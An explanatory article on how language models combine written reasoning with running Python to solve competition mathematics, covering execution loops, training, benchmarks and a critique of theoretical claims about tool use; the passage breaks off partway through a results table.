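# Tool-integrated reasoning in mathematical problem solving: how models combine written reasoning with running code, and where the combination fails

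## How a model solves a mathematics problem with a code interpreter

In tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), a large language model solves a problem by alternating between reasoning in words and running code. The model writes part of an argument and then a short program, usually in Python. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and returns whatever it prints. The model continues from the text so far, including this output, perhaps writing another program, until it states an answer. Researchers developed the method for mathematics from 2022 onwards, and it reached commercial reasoning models in 2025. Models trained for it usually score higher on competition problems than comparable models that work only in words. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the method weakens the mathematical argument.

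### Why calculation in words goes wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. It produces digits the same way, so when it writes the product of two six-digit numbers, nothing in the procedure guarantees that the digits are right. In text-only reasoning, which the literature calls chain-of-thought, the model writes out its steps in order and each step builds on earlier ones, so a wrong value early on carries into every step that depends on it.

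Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy, since at 99% per addition the chain comes out right about 60% of the time. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a model notices and corrects a mistake, as more recent models often do. Chen and colleagues also wrote that the models of 2022 could not solve polynomial or differential equations by writing out steps, and that they handled repetition inefficiently, because a loop that takes two lines of code takes a line per pass in a written solution. Models have improved a great deal since, but Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*,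 still list arithmetic errors and brittle multi-step recursion as common failures of reasoning in words.

### From one program to an alternating record

In November 2022, two groups published nearly the same method, in which the model writes the solution as a program and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. Chen and colleagues called their version Program of Thoughts, and Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called theirs program-aided language models (*PAL*). Neither group trained a model for this. They gave Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, a few worked examples to follow, with variable names such as `money_left` that tied the code to the story in the question. For algebra, the programs in Program of Thoughts called SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically.

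The benefit was largest where the sums were hardest. Gao and colleagues took GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Text-only accuracy fell from 65.6% to about 23%. With programs it fell from 72.0% to about 61%. The big numbers might have confused the model's reasoning as well as its sums, so the group also compared the written steps for the original and altered versions of 25 questions. In 16 of the 25 the steps were nearly identical, which puts the blame on arithmetic in those cases. (It also leaves nine in which the reasoning itself had changed.)

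Chen and colleagues used an external calculator to correct the arithmetic in written solutions, but this raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for a full program. They attributed the small gain to the rigid way in which the calculator's results had to be matched back to the text.

The drawback of writing one program in one pass is that the model commits to the entire solution before it sees any results. Both groups had already partly recognized that results could be fed back to the model. One of the multiple-choice problems in Program of Thoughts asks when two trains will meet. The program returns 2.05 hours, and a second prompt passes that number back to the model, which converts it to a time of day. Gao and colleagues noted that one could run a program piece by piece and feed each result back, but they kept to a single run for simplicity.

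In 2023 the design described in that remark became standard. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared three formats: reasoning in words, a single program, and an interleaved form in which the model writes a rationale, then a program, then receives the output and writes a further rationale. They argued for the third because language suits planning and abstract reasoning while programs suit exact and repetitive work. They used example solutions by GPT-4 to train open models to produce the interleaved form. In *MathCoder*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-4's Code Interpreter feature, which already behaved this way, and used special markers to label each part of a solution as text, code or execution result. In one of their examples, a group of friends spends half its money plus $50 in one city, then half the remainder plus $20 in the next, and has $40 left. The model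 sets up the equation in words, SymPy solves it, and the model then states the answer, $340.

The third stage began in 2025 with long-reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write thousands of tokens of exploratory reasoning, including false starts, before they answer. The open models reasoned in words. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, could not get DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, to mix in code through instructions and examples alone, so they built training data for it. Their models went on to win a competition, solving 34 of its 50 unpublished olympiad-style problems. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained by trial and reward to reason about when to use tools. According to OpenAI's system card, the two models run Python inside the chain of thought. Newer variants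 change the proportions of words and code. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, allow one short plan in words and then only code.

### The execution loop

The full record of an attempt is called a trajectory. Hwang and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (q,\; t_1, c_1, o_1,\; t_2, c_2, o_2,\; \ldots,\; t_N, c_N, o_N,\; a)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $t_i$ a stretch of thought in words, $c_i$ a block of code, $o_i$ the output of that code, $N$ the number of rounds and $a$ the final answer. The model writes every $t$ and $c$, and it writes $a$. The interpreter supplies every $o$. The older formats fit the same notation: text-only reasoning is $(q, t_1, a)$, and PAL is roughly $(q, c_1, o_1)$, with the output itself as the answer.

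Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, give the rule that builds the record. Let $s_{k-1}$ stand for everything after the problem up to round $k-1$, let $M$ be the model, $I$ the interpreter, and let $\oplus$ mean "append". Then

$$(t_k, c_k) = M(q \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus t_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k .$$

Each new thought therefore depends on all earlier outputs, and this is what a single program cannot offer.

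The model only generates text, and a controlling program does the rest. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. The model reasons in words, then writes a block of code. When the controlling program detects the tag that closes the block, it halts generation, extracts the code and sends it to the interpreter. It then inserts the result into the text between a second pair of tags, and the model continues with the result in its context. The system stores the model's internal computations for the earlier text, so after each pause it processes only the new output. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which by convention it puts in a box so that a script can find it.

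The interpreter runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps faulty code from harming anything else. Li, Zou and Liu first tried a very fast executor, but it shared an environment with the training run, so one illegal memory access in model-written code could crash the whole run. They switched to a slower, isolated executor. The sandbox in *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) is typical of current practice. Each call runs in its own process, with no access to the network or to files outside a working directory, and returns the printed output, any error text and a status code. Values that the program computes but does not print never reach the model, as the system prompt in *COEVO* (2026) explicitly states.

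A stateful sandbox keeps variables and functions from one code block to the next, like an open notebook session. Wang and colleagues used a Jupyter notebook for this reason, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, built a similar persistent environment because it makes code shorter and reduces errors. *COEVO*, *UnifiedPlayers* and Hwang and colleagues all use a stateless sandbox, which starts afresh at every call and is simpler to run in thousands of parallel copies. The model must then define everything again in each block, and the prompt that Hwang and colleagues wrote for their teacher model tells it to type in values from earlier results. This is harmless if the model correctly copies the value from an earlier output. But if the value came from the model's own written arithmetic, the interpreter cannot detect a mistake in it, because the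 program contains only the resulting constant. This is a copied error, and it can happen in either kind of sandbox.

When a program crashes, all these systems deliberately return the error message to the model. Li, Zou and Liu keep only the last line, since a full Python error report is mostly file paths. In one of their examples, the model has to evaluate a sixth-degree polynomial at −2 by Horner's method, a scheme of nested multiplication. Its first program fails with "TypeError: 'int' object is not subscriptable". The model then identifies the mishandled return value, writes a second program that runs, and reaches the correct answer. The interpreter cannot alert the model when a program runs without error but computes the wrong thing.

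Every system also caps the number of calls and the total length, and these caps have grown. Gou and colleagues allowed three runs and 2,048 tokens in 2023. Li, Tang and colleagues allowed 15 calls and 32,768 tokens in 2025, and Hwang and colleagues trained with up to 20 calls per attempt and later 40. Calls slow training because expensive processors sit idle while code runs. For Li, Zou and Liu, an average training step took 118 seconds with no calls, 237 with one and 288 with two, and the second call raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Systems handle the limit differently. Li, Zou and Liu ignore further requests to run code, so the model has to continue in words. Li, Tang and colleagues append a message telling the model to go on without Python. Moshkov and colleagues set a random limit of one to eight runs for each problem and attach a count of the remaining runs to every output.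 They found that the model often mentions this count in its reasoning and stops writing code when no runs remain.

### One problem, three formats

Problem 3 of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks how many integers up to 100 equal $a+b+ab$ for some distinct positive integers $a$ and $b$. It is small enough to follow through all three formats.

The key step in a text-only solution is to add 1, which gives $n+1 = (a+1)(b+1)$. So $n$ qualifies exactly when $n+1$ is a product of two different whole numbers, each at least 2. For $n$ from 1 to 100, $n+1$ takes the 100 values from 2 to 101. The 26 primes among them fail because they have no such factors. The four squares of primes (4, 9, 25 and 49) fail because their only factorisation into numbers of at least 2 uses the same number twice. Every other value works (16, for instance, is 2 × 8), so the answer is 100 −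 26 − 4 = 70.

The reasoning is short, and the possible errors are all in the counting. Many people know that there are 25 primes below 100, and plenty of training text includes this fact. A solution that uses 25 and overlooks 101 gives 71, and one that forgets about squares of primes gives 74.

The one-program format needs no idea at all:

```python
values = set()
for a in range(1, 101):
    for b in range(a + 1, 101):
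        n = a + b + a*b
        if n <= 100:
            values.add(n)
print(len(values))
```

This prints 70. The program tries every pair and collects the results in a set, so a value reached in two ways counts once. The weak point is translating the problem from English into code. If the inner loop started at `a` instead of `a + 1`, pairs with $a = b$ would be included, and the interpreter would print 74 without reporting an error.

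An interleaved attempt might go like this. In the first thought, $t_1$, the model finds the factorisation and concludes that it must count primes and squares of primes. The code $c_1$ calls `isprime` on the numbers from 2 to 101 without importing it, so the output $o_1$ is "NameError: name 'isprime' is not defined". In the second thought, the model notes the missing import. The code $c_2$ imports the function from SymPy and counts the primes up to 101 and the primes whose squares are at most 101, and $o_2$ is "26 4". The model subtracts both from 100 and answers 70. It worked out the approach and did the final subtraction in words, and the interpreter did the counting.

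Hwang and colleagues reproduce their code-first model's attempt at this problem. The model includes the factorisation in its opening plan but then abandons it, writing "let me just brute force this". Its first program prints 70. Four more programs rerun the count with a repaired loop, split the values into 48 odd and 22 even, count again in factorised form, and list the 30 numbers that do not qualify.

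### How researchers train and score these models

Two kinds of training are common, usually one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example trajectories, most often written by a stronger "teacher" model, by raising the probability it assigns to each next token. Most groups leave the interpreter's outputs out of this objective, since the model never has to write them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known, a script compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

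Scores come in two main forms, both based on sampling $k$ attempts per problem because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The average accuracy over all attempts, avg@k, estimates how likely one attempt is to succeed. The share of problems solved at least once, pass@k, can be far higher. A model with a 30% chance on every problem has an expected avg@8 of 30% and an expected pass@8 of about 94%, but a user without the answer key can't tell which attempt worked. With one attempt the two measures are the same, which is why Feng and colleagues can average 32 repetitions and label the result pass@1. Some groups also report majority@k, the accuracy of the most common answer among the $k$ attempts.

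The benchmarks are mostly school competitions. The annual contests include AIME, which has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. BeyondAIME, from ByteDance's Seed group, is designed to be harder than AIME, and Omni-MATH is a collection of several thousand olympiad-level problems sorted by field and difficulty. Because the annual contests use new problems each year, those problems are less likely to be in a model's training data, but each contest has too few problems to measure accuracy precisely. On AIME 2024, Hwang and colleagues measured 79.2% for an open four-billion-parameter model reasoning in words, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either way. A five-point gap between two systems on a single year's AIME is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

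AIME is also no longer hard for the strongest systems. In April 2025, o4-mini with a Python interpreter averaged 99.5% on that year's problems. OpenAI cautioned against comparing this score with those of models without a computer, since having one makes the exam meaningfully easier. AIME is still useful for comparing training methods on small open models, which is how most of the research uses it.

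Nearly all these benchmarks score only the final answer, so they mostly leave out proofs. Moshkov and colleagues excluded proofs from their test set because an exact-match check cannot grade them, and Li, Zou and Liu removed them from their training problems. Checking only the answer can also give full marks to faulty work. In the AIME problem above, a solution that wrongly stops at $n+1 = 100$ instead of 101 counts 99 numbers, subtracts 25 primes and 4 squares, and still gets the correct answer of 70, because 101 is prime and would have been subtracted anyway.

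## The case that an interpreter widens what a model can solve

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that an interpreter lets a model reach certain solutions that it could not in practice reach through text alone, however many attempts it made. A more modest explanation for the higher scores of models with an interpreter is that Python works as a calculator, only preventing mistakes in solutions the model would have found in words anyway. Lin and Xu support their stronger claim with two proofs and with experiments on a small open model.

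### The set of solutions a model can reach

Lin and Xu start from a limit on reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces occasionally. Fang Wu and colleagues, who described this limit earlier in 2025, call it an "invisible leash". They argue that training makes a text-only model more reliable but never leads it to a solution it had no chance of writing before.

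To make this exact, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model writes trajectory $y$ when it gets problem $x$. The model's support is the set of trajectories that have any chance at all:

$$\operatorname{supp}(p) = \{\, y : p(y\mid x) > 0 \,\}.$$

For a real language model this set is too large to be useful. The last step of the computation turns scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every possible string of tokens belongs to the support, nonsense included. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which keeps only trajectories at or above some threshold $\varepsilon$:

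$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y\mid x) \ge \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Any useful threshold for the probability of a single solution is extremely small. A model that assigns 90% probability to each token of a 5,000-token solution has about a $10^{-229}$ chance of writing that exact solution. It can still answer correctly most of the time, because an enormous number of slightly different solutions lead to the same answer.

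### A function with no shortcut

Lin and Xu's first theorem compares a text model, $q_{\text{text}}$, with the same model plus a tool, $p_{\text{TIR}}$. For some threshold and some family of problems, they claim,

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subset \operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{TIR}}),$$

where the inclusion is strict. So they have to prove that the tool model reaches something new and also that it loses nothing.

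For the gain they borrow a device from cryptography, the random oracle. This is an imaginary function $H$ that returns $m$ random bits for each new input and repeats the same bits whenever the input recurs. Nothing about the input helps to predict the output. Suppose a problem requires $H(x)$. The tool model writes a call and reads the result. The text model can write the same lead-up, but then it has to guess $m$ bits, and it succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. For a trajectory $y^*$ that contains the correct output,

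$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x) = p_{\text{TIR}}(y^*\mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}.$$

For the common hash function SHA-256, which has an output length of $m = 256$, the factor is about 1 in $10^{77}$. For any $\varepsilon$ between the two probabilities, $y^*$ is in the tool model's empirical support but not in the text model's.

This half of the proof is sound, but it depends on a function with no shortcuts, and mathematics problems usually have some. Even SHA-256, which Lin and Xu offer as the practical counterpart of a random oracle, follows a published algorithm with 64 rounds of bit operations per block. A text model with enough room and accuracy could write them out.

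The other half of the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a tool model can write any text trajectory by never calling the tool, and so gives each one a non-zero probability. That proves the inclusion for the plain support, but the theorem is about the empirical support, which includes only trajectories whose probability is above a threshold $\varepsilon$. Suppose the tool model calls Python in a fraction $\lambda$ of its attempts and otherwise writes exactly what the text model would write. A text trajectory with probability $q$ then has probability $(1-\lambda)q$, so every trajectory with $q$ between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ falls below the threshold. If the model uses Python in nine of every ten attempts, a text solution must have ten times the threshold probability under the text model to stay in the support. This loss is avoided only when $\lambda = 0$, but the random-oracle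 half of the proof requires a model that calls the tool.

The damage is limited because every trajectory with probability above $\varepsilon$ stays above $(1-\lambda)\varepsilon$. A tool model therefore loses little unless it nearly always uses code. One could also rescue the theorem as worded, because it requires only that *some* threshold and *some* problems exist. On a suitable problem, one can set $\varepsilon$ so high that no text trajectory reaches it, which makes the text model's empirical support empty and therefore a subset of any set. The theorem is then true, but it no longer shows whether adding a tool has any downside.

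### The length of a calculation written out

A text model could work through a program line by line in words instead of guessing its output, but Lin and Xu argue that it would run out of tokens. A loop that checks every number up to $N$ takes a few dozen tokens of Python whether $N$ is ten or ten million, while a written account of the same checks grows in proportion to $N$. At ten tokens a check, the 16,384-token cap in their experiments allows about 1,600 checks. They draw the same contrast for other tasks. Solving $n$ linear equations takes one call to a numerical library, but writing out the elimination takes between $n^2$ and $n^3$ tokens. Searching a graph in words requires naming every node and edge.

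They turn this into a second theorem with a different notion of reach. Two trajectories belong to the same class if they solve the problem by the same core algorithm, so a class $[y]$ stands for a strategy and ignores the wording. The cost of a trajectory counts the prompt, everything the model writes, and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is in the feasible support of a model $M$ under a token budget $B$ if some version of it has non-zero probability and fits the budget:

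$$[y] \in \operatorname{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y]:\; M(y'\mid x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \operatorname{cost}(y') \le B.$$

The probability condition rules out almost nothing, because every string has a nonzero probability. A strategy counts as feasible even if the model would produce it only once in the lifetime of the universe. The argument therefore depends entirely on length.

Lin and Xu's proof shows that for every token budget, there is some problem size beyond which the text model cannot carry out the strategy. They word the theorem more strongly, as saying that there is one problem size at which the tool model has the larger feasible support for *every* budget. That is false, because a budget of a few hundred million tokens is enough to write out a loop of ten million checks. The difference matters because budgets keep growing. Gou and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per attempt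 in 2023, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, allowed 80,000. A contest problem stays the same size, so one that was once too large for the text model can later fit well within its budget.

Token counts also leave out running time. Take the AIME problem that asks how many integers up to 100 have the form $a+b+ab$, and raise the limit to a million. The brute-force program needs only three changed numbers and takes almost the same number of tokens, but it now tries about 500 billion pairs. At ten million pairs a second, that takes about fourteen hours. The prompt for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a benchmark of exceptionally hard research-style problems, limits each Python call to 30 seconds. One extra line, which ends the inner loop as soon as the value passes the limit, cuts the search to about six million pairs and the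 run to a few seconds, but the model has to come up with that line. In the written solution, the factorisation $(a+1)(b+1)$ still works, but the last step is now to count the primes up to 1,000,001. A model may remember that there are 78,498 primes below a million. With a limit of 1,234,567 it would have to count them, and the token argument for using code would apply in full.

Lin and Xu's example of a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns has a similar gap. One line of code solves the system, but its million coefficients have to get into the sandbox first. If the problem lists them, they take up tokens in both models' prompts.

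### The cost of a tool that the model could ignore

Both proofs assume that a model with a tool can do whatever the text-only model can, because it can leave the tool unused. But a language model's output depends on its whole prompt, so describing a Python tool there can change what the model writes even if it never calls the tool. Cheng and colleagues found that switching the tool on lowered the accuracy of reasoning models that hardly ever called it.

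Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on nine kinds of task with and without code. When the largest model could interleave code calls with its reasoning, its average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 61.0%, and its score on combinatorial puzzles such as Sudoku rose from 38.1% to 70.4%. On physics problems, however, accuracy in this format fell at all three sizes, by 4, 10 and 9 points from smallest to largest. In principle, a model could make no calls and should then have matched its text score. One such fall might be noise, but three in the same direction suggest that the drop is real. An interpreter can therefore help a model solve more problems on average but fewer of some kinds, a possibility that the proofs exclude by assumption.

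### Up to 256 attempts at each problem

The experiments do not depend on the proofs. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems with Python available. They then sampled up to 256 attempts per test problem and compared the results with those of the original Qwen3-8B reasoning in text alone. The test problems were two years of AIME problems and the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems that a script can grade. The table gives pass@k as a percentage, with the tool model first and the text model second.

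| Attempts ($k$) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH, 512 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 72.3 / 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

If Python only prevented slips, the text model should catch up as the number of attempts $k$ grows, since some attempt would eventually avoid them. It partly catches up on AIME 2024, where the gap shrinks from 15 points to under 7. The AIME exams are short, so the final gaps amount to only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH gives far stronger evidence that Python does more than prevent slips, with a gap of nearly 14 points after 256 attempts.

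Lin and Xu also followed individual Omni-MATH problems. Of the 512 problems, the tool model solved 79 (15.4%) that the text model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve. Some of each will be due to luck. If a model has a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 37% of the time, so chance can easily decide whether the problem counts as solved. But luck alone would not produce nearly nine times as many gains as losses.

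The result is less clear than it looks because the tool-using model had gone through reinforcement learning and the text-only model had not. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model on the same problems, and they plot its accuracy on AIME 2025 during training, but their comparison at 256 attempts uses the untrained one. This choice is partly defensible, because Yang Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improves a text model's first attempt but often leaves it behind the original model when both get many attempts. If that held here, the untrained model would be the stronger baseline at 256 attempts, though still the weaker one at a single attempt.

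Both models were also limited to 16,384 tokens per attempt, which is tight for a model that reasons only in words. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues averaged about 15,300 tokens on BeyondAIME while making almost no tool calls, and a cap near the average length cuts off many attempts. Like the second theorem, the experiment therefore concerns what a model can solve within a particular token budget, and a higher cap might have narrowed the gap.

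Cheng and colleagues come closer to isolating the tool, because they tested the same trained model with and without it. They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models to interleave code with argument, using example solutions and then reinforcement learning. Their final stage included every problem in both a with-tool and a text-only form. These are average accuracies over five competition benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question:

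| Model size | Text only, before training | Text only, after training | With Python, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| 30 billion | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.9% |

Comparing an untrained text model with a trained tool model, as Lin and Xu do, gives gains of 14.0 points for the smaller model and 14.8 for the larger. The trained models still gain 3.5 and 5.7 points with the tool switched off, so training accounts for a quarter of the gain in the smaller model and nearly two fifths in the larger. Python accounts for the remaining 10.5 and 9.1 points. These figures might slightly overstate its contribution, since a model trained only for text might have done better without the tool than these did.

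With Python, the 30-billion-parameter model TRICE-30B scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME, compared with 71.8% for a text-only Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. On a set of 2025 olympiad problems, where most open models score near zero, TRICE-30B scored 0% without Python and 16.7% with it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model with a tool can solve problems that a larger text-only model cannot, especially those that require searching through many cases.

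### Gains on problems that resist computation

Lin and Xu tested whether the gains come only from problems that a textbook algorithm solves. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 Omni-MATH problems for "algorithmic friendliness", given its statement and the idea of its solution. The scale runs from 1, for an abstract problem that no computation settles, to 5, for one whose statement almost specifies a standard algorithm. The tool model's lead was widest on problems rated 4 or higher, but it still led by about 9 points after 256 attempts on those rated 2.5 or lower.

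This is their best evidence against the calculator theory, and it has two weaknesses. The first is the comparison with an untrained model, which matters most here because training could raise scores on abstract problems just by improving general reasoning. The second is that Gemini saw the idea of the solution, so its rating describes how the intended solution works. A model may solve a problem meant to require insight some other way, for instance by testing numbers until it finds a likely value. Python would then help with "abstract" problems by helping the model find the answer, and the grading script doesn't check the reasoning.

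### What the models use code for

Lin and Xu also read through the tool model's solutions and describe three uses of code. One is to turn an insight into a search. In their example, a polygon inscribed in a circle of radius $a+b$ has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of length $b$, with $a \ne b$, and the question is for how many pairs $(m,n)$ up to 100 such a polygon exists. The model works out in words that, with $x = a/(a+b)$, the polygon needs a solution of

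$$m\arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n\arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi .$$

The model does not find a way to solve the problem by algebra, so it writes a program that checks all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign, which guarantees a solution. The program prints 940, the correct answer. The model could not have listed 10,000 cases in words within its length limit.

The same problem also shows a limit of the budget theorem, which applies to strategies and does not rule out another solution to the *problem*. This one has a short solution in words. The left side minus $\pi$ is a convex function of $x$ (its graph curves upwards), and at the two ends of the range it equals $(n-6)\pi/6$ and $(m-6)\pi/6$. If one of $m$ and $n$ is below 6 and the other above 6, the function changes sign and the polygon exists. Short checks rule out all other cases. There are 5 × 94 pairs with $m$ the smaller number and as many with $n$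 the smaller, which makes 940. Python still helped, because it gave this model a route to the answer that it had not found in words.

A second use is exploration, where the model tests a guess on examples. One problem asks for the largest $\lambda$ such that, for all positive $p, q, r, s$, one of two related cubic equations has a root $a+bi$ with $|b| \ge \lambda|a|$. The model sets all four numbers equal, finds $\lambda = \sqrt 3$, and uses Python to compute the roots of three further cubics, all of which have a ratio $|b|/|a|$ above $\sqrt 3$. Lin and Xu credit these runs with confirming the guess and turning the model towards a rigorous proof. But the proof treats $a$ as positive and wrongly claims that *every* non-real root of such a cubic has a ratio of at least $\sqrt 3$. For $p=1$, $q=\tfrac32$, $r=s=2$, the first cubic is $z^3+3z^2+4z+2$, which has the root $-1+i$, whose ratio is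 1. A scoring script would still accept the solution because $\sqrt3$ is the correct answer. The exploration led the model to that value but did not expose the false step, because all three test cases happened to fit it.

The remaining use of code is calculation. In a geometry problem, the model places a triangle in coordinates, works out what to compute, and uses Python for the vector arithmetic. Lin and Xu argue that only searching and exploring are new strategies in the sense of their theorem, while calculation makes an existing strategy more reliable. They do not count how often each use occurs, but they report that the ordinary version of the model made only 1.3 code calls per problem on AIME 2025, the first after about 4,000 tokens of text. A training variant called ASPO raised that to 3.3 calls and moved the first one much earlier, with no measurable change in accuracy.

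Cheng and colleagues attempt the count. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label each successful solution by TRICE-30B with the main purpose of its code, choosing among four:

- **Empirical discovery:** the program computes small cases to reveal a pattern.
- **Algorithmic search:** it goes through a large set of candidates or configurations.
- **Computation offloading:** the model already knows what to compute and wants the exact result.
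- **Conjecture verification:** it checks something that the model has already derived in words.

Discovery and search were more common than plain calculation. One example of discovery asks for the sum of all "good" integers $k$ up to 1997, where $k$ is good if $a^3 = (ka+1)b + k$ for some positive integers $a < b$. The model's program tries every $a$ up to 2,000 and prints sixteen good values: 2 to 12 without a gap, then 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418. Adding these up would give the wrong answer, because the program misses most of the good values. For any $k \ge 2$, $a = k^3$ and $b = k^5 - k$ satisfy the equation, so every $k$ from 2 to 1997 is good. The unbroken run stops at 12 because $13^3 = 2197$ is beyond the program's limit. The model has to infer the full pattern from the printed list by reasoning.

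In their example of search, 60 numbers in a circle sum to zero, neighbours differ by at most 1, and the task is to find the largest possible sum of five evenly spaced numbers. A standard optimisation library returns 15. The code does nearly all the solving, but its output doesn't explain why 15 is the maximum.

The labels cover only solved problems, so they don't show which uses of code *cause* success. A model would also have to label failed attempts, and text-only solutions of the same problems, before anyone could say that exploration helps more than arithmetic. Even so, both analyses make the pure calculator theory hard to maintain for models of this size.

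### How much Python adds for the strongest models

Qwen3-8B is a small model, and text-only reasoning has improved quickly since 2025. If a frontier model makes few mistakes in its written reasoning and has room for very long arguments, the interpreter has fewer mistakes to correct. Testing this requires scores for the same model with and without Python, and few developers publish both.

The cleanest 2026 comparisons of the same model with and without tools come from ArXivMath, a set of final-answer problems that the MathArena project extracts each month from the abstracts of new research papers. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. The test had 49 problems and four runs of each, or 196 attempts, so the scores differ by one attempt. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored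 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of five attempts. Both gaps are too small to separate from chance. Five attempts could mean one problem that the model always solves with tools and never without, plus one stray success. Anthropic does not name the tools used in either test. It also warns that Mythos 5.1 may have seen some of the source abstracts in training, which would raise both scores and leave less room for tools to improve them.

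Mythos 5.1 gained less from tools than the nine or ten points that Python added in the tests of Cheng and colleagues, which suggests that the benefit shrinks as text reasoning improves. The evidence is weak, because a model that already scores 91% can gain at most nine points. Mythos 5.1 also got 17 of the 196 attempts wrong without tools and 12 with them, which would be a substantial cut in errors if it held up on a larger test. AIME has the same ceiling. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), an independent leaderboard, stopped testing new models on the exam once scores had saturated, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place at 98.13%. Opus 5 also earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools.

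Larger gaps appear on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in dozens of subjects, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1, the sister model of Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. The tools included web search and page retrieval as well as code execution, so the four-point gain may not come from running code at all. Search can help substantially even in mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems (5% of the set) that no other system solved. OpenAI's GPT-5 had twice as many runs but solved only one problem that the others missed.

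FrontierMath scores can't show how much Python helps, because Epoch gives every model a Python tool and there are no matching scores without it. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the scores, notes that they measure mathematical ability with computational tools, not pen-and-paper reasoning. The benchmark would otherwise be a natural place to look for a large effect, since it has hundreds of original problems that can take specialists hours or days.

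The strongest models still gain a lot from software on tasks that are hard to do in words. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% with a software container and an image-cropping tool. A small gain on mathematics therefore doesn't show that frontier models have stopped benefiting from tools in general, and it may reflect the choice of problems. Contest writers pick numbers that let a person finish by hand, which is why Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to developers reporting AIME and HMMT scores with Python. Lin and Xu's budget theorem is about problems that grow, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, where text-only accuracy collapsed once the numbers became large. Neither AIME nor ArXivMath varies the size of its problems like this, so a small average gain on them is compatible with a large gain on the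 problems the theorem describes.

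## The case that interleaving must be taught: learning from example solutions

Lin and Xu measured gains in a model they had trained to use Python, as did Cheng and colleagues. Without such training, a strong model may hardly use the interpreter and may even score lower than it does with no tool. Many people who build these systems conclude that mixing words and code is a separate skill, which a model doesn't acquire by learning mathematics and programming side by side. In their view, poor training causes the familiar failures (code that comes too late, code that only confirms an answer, long runs of failing calls), and better training can remove them.

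### A tool without training

Cheng and colleagues gave a Python tool to three Qwen3 models and sampled 400 attempts from each on BeyondAIME problems. Two had learned to reason at length before answering, and the third was an ordinary instruction-following model.

| Model | Text only | Python available | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
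| Reasoning, 30 billion | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Instruction-following, 30 billion | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

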